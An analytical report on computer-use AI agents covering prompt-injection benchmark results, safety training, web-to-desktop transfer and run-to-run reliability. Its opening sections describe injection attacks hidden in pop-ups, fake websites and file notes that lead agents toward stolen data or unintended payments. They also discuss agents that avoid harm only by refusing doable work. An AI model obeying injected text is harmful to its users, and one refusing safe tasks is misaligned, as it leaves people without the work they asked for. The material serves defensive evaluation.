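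For its benchmark, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that transferred well between models and ran them in 37 scenarios. The harmful outcomes include stolen or destroyed data and unintended payments. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
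| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 4.1% of cases when it operated a graphical interface, compared with 0.3% in coding and none in other tool use. The 4.1% rate is the relevant one for a computer-use agent and is four times the headline rate, but it is imprecise because it comes from very few successes. Across all settings, the attacks worked in only five of 7,124 runs.

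Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic, with an overall attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested Claude without its dedicated prompt-injection defences, so a developer whose cloud lacks the scan can use these figures as a rough guide. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards.

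The benchmark probably understates the danger from a determined attacker. It replays attacks that people wrote against other models, and Anthropic acknowledges that models usually do worse on attacks tailored to them. The competition let participants adapt their attacks but also showed them the agent's full conversation, which an attacker who can only edit a web page would not see.

The rate also depends heavily on which attacks are used. In an earlier version of the test, Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic then added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and its report gives a rate of 4.8% for the same model. Anthropic also changed how some requests fell back to an older model, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference. Still, a single percentage from one version of the test is a weak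 basis for deciding to let an agent use a mailbox unsupervised.

The Decoder also reported that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. Even if each scenario were an independent trial, no successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% (3 ÷ 129) at the 95% confidence level. A developer's own harness may also lack the protections in Anthropic's products.

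Older results were much worse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4 was vulnerable 24% to 47% of the time on the InjecAgent benchmark in 2024. The tests differ too much to measure the improvement exactly, but the best models have clearly become harder to attack. The figures for Fable 5.1 are already for an older model, since Anthropic announced a newer one on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

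### Training for safety and task completion together

A model could avoid every attack by refusing all work. In a September 2026 study, Kang and colleagues tried to prevent this by training a small model to finish ordinary tasks, work around hazards and refuse only when there was no safe way to proceed.

The researchers started with desktop tasks that a script could check, then added a hazard to some of them without changing the user's goal. The hazards were deceptive pop-ups, text that requested an unauthorised action, imitation websites, exposed passwords and malicious notes in files. Every task still had a safe solution. On an imitation website, for example, the agent could type the official address into the browser and continue there.

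A detector checked the environment after every step, because an agent might trigger a hazard and then restore the screen before the run ended. Each run's score was its completion score multiplied by a safety score of 1 or 0, so an agent that finished the task unsafely got zero. Giving up on a task that could be done safely also lost the agent the completion score.

The researchers first trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on 2,740 recorded runs. Of these, 2,199 showed ordinary tasks, 460 showed an agent recognising a hazard and finishing safely, and 81 showed refusals. They then used reinforcement learning on another 961 ordinary tasks. They mainly measured the success rate on OSWorld and the share of OS-BLIND cases in which the agent avoided the harmful outcome.

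| Training | OSWorld success | Harm avoided on OS-BLIND |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Training on ordinary tasks made the model more capable but hardly any safer. The 81 refusals accounted for most of the improvement on OS-BLIND. Replacing the hazard examples with more refusals reduced OSWorld success to 43.2% and barely changed harm avoidance. So learning to continue safely from the hazard examples seems to preserve the model's ability to do useful work, though it contributed little to the safety score.

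That safety score has a serious limitation, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge. OS-BLIND counts a case as safe if the harmful outcome does not occur, whether the agent found a safe route, refused or got lost, so an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score. The model may have learned from the refusal examples only when to stop, so their large effect does not show that it can finish the job safely in a hostile environment.

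Anthropic's results also suggest that refusing harmful requests and resisting injection are separate skills. In its test of 112 malicious computer-use tasks, Opus 5 refused 93.75%, while Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, refused 85.71%. On Gray Swan's injection benchmark, Fable 5.1 did much better than Opus 5. The injection result matters more when choosing a model for a desktop with an open mailbox, because the user's request is harmless and the danger comes from what the agent reads.

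Kang and colleagues' model still failed to avoid harm in more than a third of the OS-BLIND cases. This kind of training could help a self-managed agent that uses an open-weight model, but it is far too weak to replace the approval step before Send.

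## How web training carries over to desktop software

Training data for computer-use agents is much easier to collect from websites than from desktop programs. A web page's code lists its links and buttons and their labels, so a script can gather millions of examples, whereas desktop programs often provide incomplete descriptions of their controls. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (Feizi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) notes that large collections exist for websites and phones but that good ones for the desktop are scarce. This scarcity matters to anyone who runs their own machine so that an agent can use a desktop program.

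### What the two settings share and what the desktop adds

An agent trained only on websites would already have practised many of the skills needed for the spreadsheet job, such as reading figures from a page, filling in forms, opening menus, scrolling to find something out of view and trying again after a missed click. The mouse and keyboard also work the same way. Zhou and colleagues' testing platform uses one set of actions for desktops and browsers, and a separate set for phones.

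Desktop work also involves files, windows and system tools, often in several programs at once, and requires longer plans, according to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026). To copy figures into a spreadsheet, the agent has to find the right file, switch windows without losing its place and save the result. Many websites save changes automatically, so an agent trained on them may well close the spreadsheet program without saving.

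Desktop programs also hide a lot of state. A spreadsheet cell that displays 4210 may contain a number, text that looks like one, or a formula whose result will change when another cell does, and some rows may be hidden. Websites have hidden state too, such as the contents of a basket, but an online shop usually displays everything that matters on one page before the customer pays.

Grounding, which means finding an intended control's position on the screen, is also harder on desktop. Feizi and colleagues collected 56,000 screenshots from 87 desktop programs and had people label almost every visible element. The average screenshot had 64 labelled elements, compared with 11 or 12 in two large web collections, partly because the labelling was more thorough. Desktop elements were also smaller, covering an average of 0.13% of the screen, compared with 0.33% in one of the web collections. On a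 1920 × 1080 screen, a square element of average size would be about 52 pixels wide in the desktop collection and 83 in the web one.

Data that scripts collect from web pages tends to favour elements with text, while desktop toolbars rely on small icons. When Feizi and colleagues trained models on their desktop screenshots, accuracy improved most on icons.

Poor grounding can limit an otherwise capable model. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, completed 23.0% of OSWorld's tasks by itself. When o3 only planned the steps and a small model trained on desktop screenshots located where to click, the pair completed 50.6%. Different harnesses may explain part of the gap, but it is large enough to suggest that o3 often chose the right target and clicked in the wrong place.

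### Why the 2025 scores do not measure transfer

In January 2025, OpenAI reported that its Computer-Using Agent scored 87.0% on WebVoyager, 58.1% on WebArena and 38.1% on OSWorld. WebVoyager uses live websites such as Amazon and Google Maps, WebArena uses self-hosted imitations of shops, forums and similar sites, and OSWorld uses desktop operating systems. Because the benchmarks set different tasks, the gap between the WebVoyager and OSWorld scores doesn't show that the agent lost more than half its skill when it moved from the web to the desktop.

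The agent's scores on the two web benchmarks, WebVoyager and WebArena, differ by 29 points, which is more than the 20 points between WebArena and OSWorld. OpenAI described most WebVoyager tasks as relatively simple. People scored 78.2% on WebArena and 72.4% on OSWorld, so the agent reached 74% of the human score on WebArena and 53% on OSWorld. This gap could come from the choice of tasks, the step limits, or how much the model was trained on each kind of software.

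More recent results point the other way. Zhou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 scored 78.7% on OSWorld and only 51.7% on WebArena, but this gap doesn't mean that the model learned on desktops and failed to adapt to the web. Among small open-weight models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B both scored about 27% on OSWorld, but UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 46.2% on WebVoyager and Qwen3.5-4B scored 12.2%.

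OpenAI also tested the agent on formatting a short text in an online HTML editor, and it succeeded in four of ten attempts. OpenAI attributed the failures to imprecise text editing and an interface that the model had rarely seen in training. General training on the web was therefore not enough even for this browser task.

To measure transfer, researchers need to test one model on desktop tasks, train it further on websites alone, and then repeat the same test.

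### Training on generated websites

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *INFINITEWEB*, ran this kind of experiment with websites written by a language model. Their system starts from a short description, such as "online bookstore website", and a picture of a real page whose style it imitates. GPT-5 writes realistic tasks for the site, then the data and code that those tasks require. The system tests the code, and GPT-5 repairs it when a test fails. Each site takes about 20 minutes and costs $1.93.

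Every task has a checker that can give partial credit. In one task, the agent has to subscribe to a restaurant's newsletter. It gets 0.35 for submitting a suitable form, 0.30 if the site stores a matching record and 0.35 if the site confirms the subscription. Partial credit helps because this kind of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task, and attempts that all get the same score provide nothing to learn from. In a test of 4,000 tasks with four attempts each, scores differed between attempts on 767 tasks with partial credit, compared with 174 with pass-or-fail scoring.

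The researchers then trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 600 tasks from shops, booking services, social networks and other sites. Each task stayed within a single website, and the model attempted it eight times, with at most 15 steps per attempt. They tested the model on three benchmarks before and after training.

| Benchmark | Before | After 600 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 23.0% | 28.7% |
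| OSWorld (desktop) | 24.5% | 31.4% |
| MobileWorld (phone apps) | 6.4% | 10.3% |

The desktop score rose by 6.9 points, at least as much as the score on real websites did. It rose steadily with more training, reaching 27.3% after 200 tasks and 29.7% after 400.

Each OSWorld score is the average of three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points before training and 1.0 after it, so chance variation between runs is very unlikely to explain the 6.9-point rise. But if the three runs were repeated tests of one trained model, they don't show how much the score would vary from one training run to another.

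A control experiment suggests that extra practice alone was not enough. When the same model was trained on 600 tasks from websites made by Claude Code, its OSWorld score rose by only 0.7 points. Those sites had fewer than half as many pages as those in the main experiment, and their pages were often inconsistent with each other. Web training seems to help only when the websites work properly. This makes sense because a broken shop site can penalise an agent for doing the right thing.

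UI-TARS-1.5-7B could already complete almost a quarter of the desktop tasks before the web training, so the training improved an existing skill, and a model with no desktop experience might gain much less. The experiment also didn't include a comparison run on 600 desktop tasks, so it does not show how much a developer loses by choosing the cheaper web data.

The final score is also hard to compare with scores from elsewhere. Feizi and colleagues list the same model at 29.6% on OSWorld without the web training, and Zhou and colleagues measured it at 27.5% in one set of tests and 29.4% in another. These scores are three to five points above Zhang and colleagues' starting score, so their 6.9-point gain is meaningful only within their own set-up.

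### Which programs improved

The changes behind the average vary widely between programs. The last column below multiplies each program's change by its number of OSWorld tasks, using Zhou and colleagues' counts. The results are fractional because the scores are averages.

| Program | Tasks | Before | After | Extra tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 46 | 22.9% | 36.9% | 6.4 |
| Several programs together | 101 | 3.8% | 9.7% | 6.0 |
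| GIMP (image editor) | 26 | 51.9% | 69.2% | 4.5 |
| Operating system | 24 | 34.8% | 45.8% | 2.6 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | 26.7% | 40.0% | 2.0 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 23 | 39.1% | 47.8% | 2.0 |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 47 | 11.7% | 12.8% | 0.5 |
| VS Code (code editor) | 23 | 63.0% | 65.2% | 0.5 |
| VLC (media player) | 17 | 34.2% | 35.3% | 0.2 |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 47 | 29.7% | 29.8% | Less than 0.1 |

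Most of the improvement came from outside the Chrome tasks, which account for only about a quarter of the 25 extra tasks. The gain across the other 323 tasks is about 5.7 points. Improvement on the Chrome tasks is weak evidence of transfer to desktop software because Chrome is a web browser.

Calc and Impress together make up a quarter of the benchmark but contributed only about half a task to the improvement. For the spreadsheet job, the training made the agent better at the browser half of the work but left it almost as poor at the spreadsheet half. The agent's score on tasks that combine programs more than doubled, but it still failed nine out of ten of them.

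The paper gives the spread between runs only for the overall score, but that is enough for a rough estimate for each program. The standard error of the overall change is

√((1.2² + 1.0²) ÷ 3) ≈ 0.9 points.

If every task varied equally from run to run, the error for one program would be √(369 ÷ its number of tasks) times the error for all 369 tasks. That would be about 2.5 points for Chrome, Calc and Impress, and about 3.5 for GIMP and Writer.

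By this estimate, the gains in Chrome and GIMP are about five times their standard errors and almost certainly real. The gain in Writer is less convincing because a single Writer task is worth more than four points and the score did not rise steadily. It fell from 39.1% to 34.8% after 200 tasks, recovered to 37.7% after 400 and reached 47.8% only at the end. The changes in Calc and Impress are indistinguishable from zero, but the data are also compatible with a true gain of about five points in either.

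### Whether better habits explain the gains

To find the reason, Zhang and colleagues examined the agent's recorded actions on tasks that the original model had failed in every run and the trained model had completed in every run. They identified three habits that the trained model seemed to have learned from websites.

The trained model was more persistent than the original. When asked to change VS Code's language to Arabic, the original model paged through the list, decided that Arabic was not visible and gave up after five steps. The trained model typed the name, scrolled, cleared the box and tried again until it found the option. It was also better at finishing tasks. When asked to install Spotify, the original model stopped at the search results, while the trained model clicked Install, entered the password and waited for the installation to finish. The trained model was also less likely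 to get stuck in a loop. In Thunderbird, the original model attached a file correctly, then spent its remaining 11 steps opening and closing the file picker.

These habits plausibly help in any program, and the researchers say they apply equally to image editors, office suites and system tools. The scores support only part of that claim. An agent that gives up less easily should also have improved in Calc and Impress, where it had failed many tasks, but it did not. Even the persistence example comes from a program where the overall gain was only about half a task.

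The researchers chose only examples that had the same outcome in every run. This removes lucky successes, but it also leaves out tasks on which the trained model did worse. The recordings show that the habits helped in some cases, but not how much of the 6.9 points they account for.

A narrower explanation fits the scores better. Persistence helps when an agent is close to the right control and only has to keep looking, as with the language list. It helps much less when the agent doesn't know how to do the task, such as writing a lookup formula, which shopping and booking sites give it little practice at.

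Small icons are a less likely explanation for the poor results in Calc and Impress, because GIMP is full of them and its results improved more than any other program's. But the 15-step limit may have contributed. Even a persistent agent can run out of steps on a spreadsheet task that involves many cells, so the Calc tasks are worth repeating with a higher limit.

### From the desktop to the web

Evidence of transfer in the opposite direction dates back to the first public computer-use model. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* (2024) describes training Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access. Anthropic was surprised by how quickly Claude generalised from them, and noted that the model corrected itself and retried when it met an obstacle.

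This result is encouraging, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from the training, because Anthropic credited it partly to Claude's other skills and gave no score for the same model without the training. The model had generalised widely, but it still failed most of OSWorld's tasks.

In *DeskForge*, Gurbuz, Nassar and colleagues (2026) trained four models to find controls on crowded Linux desktops, a task known as grounding, then tested them on other kinds of screen. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy rose by 14.4 points on desktop screens, 10.8 on phone screens and 6.4 on web pages, even though the training data included no phone screens. UI-R1-3B, which already specialised in graphical interfaces, gained 5.7 points on desktops but less than one point each on phones and the web.

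Better grounding also helped agents finish tasks on websites. The researchers kept the same planning model and changed only the model that found positions on the screen. The agent completed 31 of 119 browser tasks with the original Qwen3.5-4B and 50 with the trained version. All four models improved on this test. But the desktop scenes in the training data included browsers, so some of the gain probably came from practice on web pages.

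Feizi and colleagues trained mainly on desktop software, but their larger model also did well on web pages, finding the right place in 81.9% of the web examples in one benchmark. The model ranked just behind it overall scored higher on those examples, at 85.3%. The researchers suggest adding web and phone data to the training.

### A desktop specialist that fails on one web test

EvoCUA-8B, an open-weight model specialized for desktop use, scored 35.6% on OSWorld and only 5.8% on WebVoyager when Zhou and colleagues tested it. This seems like much stronger evidence against relying on transfer, but their results on two other web benchmarks make the failure look rather different.

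| Model | OSWorld | WebVoyager | WebArena | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 35.6% | 5.8% | 10.8% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general model) | 28.1% | 29.3% | 7.1% | 53.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 27.5% | 46.2% | 9.1% | 18.4% |

MiniWoB++ is a set of short exercises on simple web pages. EvoCUA-8B scored highest of these three models on both MiniWoB++ and WebArena, so it can clearly operate a web page. Much of the difference must come from something specific to WebVoyager or to how the harness ran it.

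One possible cause is how the model ends a task. In Zhou and colleagues' version of WebVoyager, another model judges the final answer and the last three screenshots, whereas OSWorld's scripts check the outcome. A model that has learned to change a file and stop might find the right web page and still fail because it never writes down the answer. The screenshots were also smaller, at 1280 × 720 pixels instead of 1920 × 1080. Nobody has isolated these causes, but settings clearly matter for this model, which scored seven points higher on OSWorld, at 42.8%, in a separate set of tests by the same researchers.

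Qwen3.5-4B completed 4.4% of a set of WebVoyager tasks when the harness kept only the latest screenshot and the model's reasoning was off. Turning reasoning on raised the score to 14.8%. After training on about 2,000 successful web runs by GPT-5.5, the model scored 60.0% on tasks it had not practised. So a very low web score can be quick to fix, perhaps because the model mainly lacks a suitable way of working. A developer who sees such a score should check the harness and the final answers before concluding that the model can't use websites.

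### Separate experts and interference

Training an agent on every kind of software at once can teach it conflicting lessons. On a desktop, going back may mean closing a window, while on a phone it means pressing the back button. Websites and desktop software conflict less because both use a mouse and keyboard, but a single click that opens a link on a web page often only selects a file on the desktop.

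The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, describes training separate experts for phone, desktop, web and research tasks. Phone tasks involve frequent pop-ups and sensitive actions that need the user's approval. Desktop tasks mix clicking with typed commands that manage files and the system. On the web, pages change as the agent works. Research tasks require finding and comparing sources through a search service.

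The team trains each expert mostly on data from its own setting, adding a controlled share from the others to preserve skills that work everywhere and to keep the expert from adapting too narrowly. It then merges the experts into one model by combining their trained parameters. Users need a single model that works in every setting, and merging provides one with little extra training. The merged model scored 79.5% on OSWorld and 73.6% on WebArena, so the approach can produce a capable agent, but those scores do not show that merging works better than training on a mixture from the start.

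In *UI-MOPD*, Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly compared several approaches on desktops and phones, but not on websites. All the versions below started from the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

| Training | OSWorld (desktop) | MobileWorld (phone) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 33.9% | 7.7% |
| Desktop examples only | 35.8% | 0% |
| Phone examples only | 35.8% | 12.8% |
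| A mixture of both | 35.0% | 6.4% |
| Merging by averaging parameters | 36.5% | 6.8% |
| Merging by a method called TIES | 36.8% | 0% |
| A separate teacher for each platform | 38.2% | 12.0% |

Desktop training reduced the number of phone tasks the model completed from nine of 117 to zero, while phone training improved the desktop score as much as desktop training did. Interference can therefore run in one direction only. The drop in phone tasks is small in absolute terms. The zero score also suggests that the model may have started using desktop actions on a phone, which would be a narrower fault than forgetting how apps work.

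The most successful method used two larger models as teachers, one trained on desktops and the other on phones. As the smaller model attempted tasks on both platforms, training moved its choices towards those that the teacher for that platform would have made. Picking the teacher at random instead of by platform lowered the scores to 36.4% and 9.4%.

Model size also matters. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture scored 44.4% on the desktop, only about two points below the 46.3% of a desktop specialist of the same size, and it matched the phone specialist at 16.2%. Interference may therefore be a bigger problem for someone who runs a small model on their own hardware than for a customer of a large vendor.

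Lian and colleagues' poor results from merging don't necessarily contradict Alibaba's approach, since Alibaba's experts all saw some data from the other settings, which may have kept them similar enough to combine. For the web and the desktop, the more relevant warning is that specialising a model on one company program could damage skills it already had. Anyone who trains a model this way should retest it on browser tasks.

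### When only the app changes

Transfer can fail even when the platform stays the same. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical goals in different Android apps. One goal was to set an alarm for 6:00 PM, and the agent succeeded if the clock app had an active alarm for that time, however the agent had created it. The test covered 100 kinds of task in 52 apps. The researchers made sure a person could complete every combination with the same six actions as the agents.

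Eleven agents completed 38.7% of the tasks in the 11 apps from AndroidWorld, an established benchmark, and 27.3% of the tasks in 41 new apps. When only the app changed, the success rate fell by 11.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 14.1), a relative drop of almost 30%.

The drop does not come from developers having trained their models on AndroidWorld's tasks, though they may have done so. The researchers also wrote new tasks for the original apps, and performance on those fell by about as much when the app changed. The models could still have known the original apps well, or those apps could be easier to use. Checking that people can finish a task doesn't show that it is equally easy in every app.

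The researchers also tried to find out what the agents were missing. Giving them a list of steps that did not mention any particular app raised success by 3.2 points in five categories of app and lowered it by 3.5 in the other five. Adding a separate model to find positions on the screen did not remove the drop either. The agents seemed to need to know where a function is in a particular app and what it is called there.

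Grounding by itself, which means finding a control once the agent knows which one it needs, appears to carry over to new programs much better. Gurbuz and colleagues kept three desktop programs out of their training data. Qwen3.5-4B gained 11.4 points on scenes that included those programs and 11.6 on new scenes without them, although in the scenes that included them, the control it had to find was not always in the unfamiliar program.

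OSWorld can't reveal this kind of failure in office work, because it tests only one spreadsheet program, one word processor and one presentation program. Zhou and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results, since they tested their desktop models on the same programs used in training. An agent that does well in LibreOffice Calc may still struggle with the same task in Excel or a company's accounting software.

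A user can supply some of the missing knowledge in the prompt. In OpenAI's 2025 trials, the agent found a London concert hall on a booking site in three of ten attempts with an ordinary request, and in eight of ten when the user stated the exact hours and told it to look in the site's filters. Ten attempts are too few to measure the benefit precisely, but the same approach should work for desktop software. The operator can include a short note in every run that says which menu contains the import command and where to save the file. On a self-managed machine, the note stays accurate until somebody updates the program.

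## Why the same task succeeds once and fails the next time

An agent may complete a spreadsheet task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, even with the same model and instructions and a fresh copy of the same desktop. Most published scores don't show this variation because they give the share of tasks that succeeded in a single run or an average over several runs. An operator who runs a task every evening needs to know how reliably that task succeeds when repeated.

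### Counting repeated runs

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. For a single run, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, Pass@k never falls and Pass^k never rises. Pass@k suits work where somebody can pick the good attempt and discard the rest, but Pass^k is the right measure for a job like payroll, where every run counts.

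To estimate Pass^k for one task, a researcher runs it n times, counts c successes and calculates C(c,k) ÷ C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The result is the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. A benchmark's Pass^k is the average over its tasks.

Suppose the spreadsheet job succeeds in runs 1 and 2 and fails in run 3. The three possible pairs are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3. Only the first pair contains two successes, so Pass^2 is C(2,2) ÷ C(3,2) = 1/3. Every pair contains at least one success, so Pass@2 is 1.

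| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@k | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass^k | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Squaring the success rate would give 4/9 for Pass^2. That is too high on average, because squaring also counts each successful run paired with itself.

A few runs give little information about a task's true success rate. A task that succeeds three times out of three could still have a true success rate as low as 37%, because at that rate three straight successes would happen about 5% of the time. With ten successes out of ten, the same lower bound rises to 74%.

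### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran several agents repeatedly on OSWorld's desktop tasks. One agent combined GPT-5 with Agent S3, a harness that some of the same researchers had built. Over ten runs, it completed about 78% of the tasks at least once (Pass@10) and about 36% every time (Pass^10). The same agent therefore succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about 42% of the tasks.

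In the researchers' three-run tests, GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6% of single runs and completed 45.4% of tasks in all three runs, a measure called Pass^3. If every task were equally hard, Pass^3 would be 19.1% (0.576³). If every task either always worked or never did, Pass^3 would be 57.6%. The observed figure is about two thirds of the way from 19.1% to 57.6%, so the tasks must differ greatly in difficulty. The other two leading models in the study had the same pattern.

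| Model | One run | Three runs, if tasks were equally hard | Three runs, observed | Chance that two more runs succeed after one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.576 | 0.191 | 0.454 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.702 | 0.346 | 0.612 | 87% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.508 | 0.131 | 0.357 | 70% |

The last column is the observed three-run figure divided by the single-run rate. A benchmark average is thus a poor guide to any particular job. A job that has worked once will probably work again, but not reliably enough to leave a task like payroll unsupervised.

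Differences in difficulty between tasks limit what repeated attempts can achieve. If all the tasks were equally hard, GPT-5 would succeed at least once in ten attempts on more than 99.9% of them. It actually did so on 78%, and the rest probably needed a different approach more than another attempt.

Newer models still succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others. *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of professional desktop work, reports that Kimi K2.6 succeeded in 28.7% of single runs on a subset of its tasks and completed 45.6% of those tasks at least once in six runs. If every run of every task had the same 28.7% chance of success, the second figure would have been 87%. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a data-analysis benchmark, GLM-5.3-Flash completed 54.2% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 31.2% in all three. *DMAIC-Bench* doesn't involve operating a desktop,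 so it is weaker evidence about computer-use agents.

Repeating an identical task is also easier than real office work, where the figures change every day. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on ten versions of each type of task in ServiceNow, a business software platform. Depending on the model, agents that worked through software tools succeeded on at least one version of 33% to 55% of the task types, but no agent succeeded on all ten versions of any type. An operator should therefore test the spreadsheet job with several days' figures, including a day with a missing value or an unusually long table.

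### Random choices by the model

A language model normally picks each token at random from a weighted list, so the same screenshot can lead to different clicks. Setting the "temperature" to 0 makes the model pick the most likely token every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also used batch-invariant inference, which stops other requests on the same server from slightly changing the model's calculations. With both, identical input should produce identical output.

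They tried this on three open-weight models. In a further test, each model also wrote a plan from the instructions and the first screenshot, then followed that plan in every run. The table gives Pass^3.

| Model | Normal sampling | No random sampling | No random sampling, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.222 | 0.166 | 0.219 |
| OpenCUA | 0.125 | 0.180 | 0.188 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.169 |

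Removing randomness from the agents' choices helped OpenCUA and UI-TARS but hurt Qwen, and all three effects were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that some randomness lets an agent adapt to small changes on the screen. This seems plausible, because an agent that always makes the most likely choice will repeat a useless click for as long as the screen stays the same.

UI-TARS's runs still differed without random sampling. It succeeded in 29.0% of single runs but completed only 20.5% of tasks in all three runs. If identical input produced identical output, the differences must have started on the desktop, perhaps with a web page that took half a second longer to load. One different screenshot early in a run can change every later action.

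This remedy is also unavailable to many operators. GPT-5's service, for example, requires a temperature of 1. Anyone running an open-weight model can easily change the temperature, but should test both values because the better one depends on the model.

### Cosmetic changes to the desktop

To test how much appearance matters, the researchers made two altered desktops. In both, they changed the cursor size, the icon style, the time zone and the position of the dock (the bar of program icons). They also changed the wallpaper in one. They then compared three runs on the normal desktop with a set of three runs, one on each desktop.

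Claude's Pass^3 fell from 0.612 to 0.557, so the agent reliably completed about 20 fewer of the 361 tasks. GPT-5's fell from 0.454 to 0.416, a drop that could be due to chance. Kimi's barely changed, from 0.357 to 0.355, perhaps because it was already inconsistent on an unchanged desktop.

The researchers changed everything at once, so it's impossible to tell which change caused the problem. The time zone is arguably more than a cosmetic change, since it can alter the dates that programs display. Still, the result is a good reason to start each run from the same image, with the same window positions and no pending notifications. Websites can still change their layout, however, and the operator still has to update the image for security, which is a reason to repeat the tests each time.

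### Instructions with more than one meaning

One OSWorld task asks the agent to "Make Times New Roman the default Font". GPT-5 changed the default in the open document, but the checker looked for a change to the default for all future documents. Another task asked for a "note" on a slide. Kimi added a comment, but the checker expected speaker notes. Both readings were reasonable. If an agent picks one reading on one run and the other on the next, its result changes even if it carries out the steps correctly both times.

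Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had GPT-5 read each task's checker and rewrite the instructions to include whatever the checker required. People corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites, 20 that made the task impossible and five that gave away too much of the answer. The researchers also allowed the agent up to five retries after a failure. In one version the agent learned only that it had failed, while in the other a simulated user described what was wrong. The table gives Pass^3 for each.

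| Model | Original | Clarified in advance | Retries with no explanation | Retries with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.454 | 0.576 | 0.557 | 0.632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.612 | 0.673 | 0.668 | 0.706 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.496 | 0.634 |

For GPT-5 and Claude, one run with clear instructions was slightly better than up to five retries without an explanation, and much cheaper. Kimi gained more from retrying. Retrying worked better with an explanation for all three models, especially Kimi.

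Some of this improvement would not carry over to ordinary work, because the rewritten instructions also described quirks of the checkers. For example, one task asks for five addresses, but its checker accepts exactly three. The simulated user also gave feedback that few real users could, such as the exact configuration key and value needed when Claude changed the wrong power setting.

One example closely resembles the spreadsheet job. The agent had to add a row about the researcher Yann LeCun to an existing table, using figures from Google Scholar. With the original instructions, the agent had to find the right profile and work out which figures belonged in which columns, and it often left out the row or filled it in wrongly. The revised instructions gave the file's location, the profile's address, the order of the six columns and a reminder to save. Success rose from 0% to 100%. An operator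 can write instructions this detailed once and reuse them every evening.

### Plans that change between runs

Even with clear instructions, an agent may use a menu in one run and a command line in the next, and one may work better than the other. The fixed plans in the earlier test didn't consistently do better than normal sampling, probably because the model wrote them before it had tried the task.

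Next, starting with the clarified instructions, the researchers ran each task several times and had a model compare the successes with the failures. The model used this comparison to write advice and a plan for the next round, then revised both after another round. It wrote no advice for tasks that had succeeded every time.

GPT-5's Pass^3 rose from 0.576 to 0.618 and then 0.651. Kimi's rose from 0.382 to 0.435 and then fell to 0.424. Claude's fell from 0.673 to 0.632 and then rose to 0.662. The researchers suspect that Claude solved many tasks with code, which changes files without changing the screen much, so the model writing the advice missed important steps.

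Anthropic similarly recommends including screenshots and tool calls from a successful run in the prompt for repeatable tasks. This is worth trying for the spreadsheet job, but Claude's result is a reason to measure Pass^k before and after. The record should include any commands the agent ran as well as the screenshots.

### An unchanged score can hide changed results

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 97 kinds of web control, such as date pickers, sliders and editable tables. People complete the typical task in two steps. The researchers ran several agents twice on a subset of 278 tasks.

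GPT-5 mini, working only from screenshots, completed 146 tasks (52.5%) in each of two runs. But 48 tasks (17.3%) changed outcome between the runs, with 24 going from success to failure and 24 from failure to success. Only 122 tasks (43.9%) succeeded in both runs.

A developer who changes the harness and compares only the totals could miss 48 changed results. Comparing task by task would reveal them, but ordinary variation might account for all 48. Running the old harness twice as well would show how many results change when nothing else does. Stronger agents varied less. Gemini 3 Flash, with access to the page's structure, averaged 95.1%, and only 2.5% of its tasks changed outcome.

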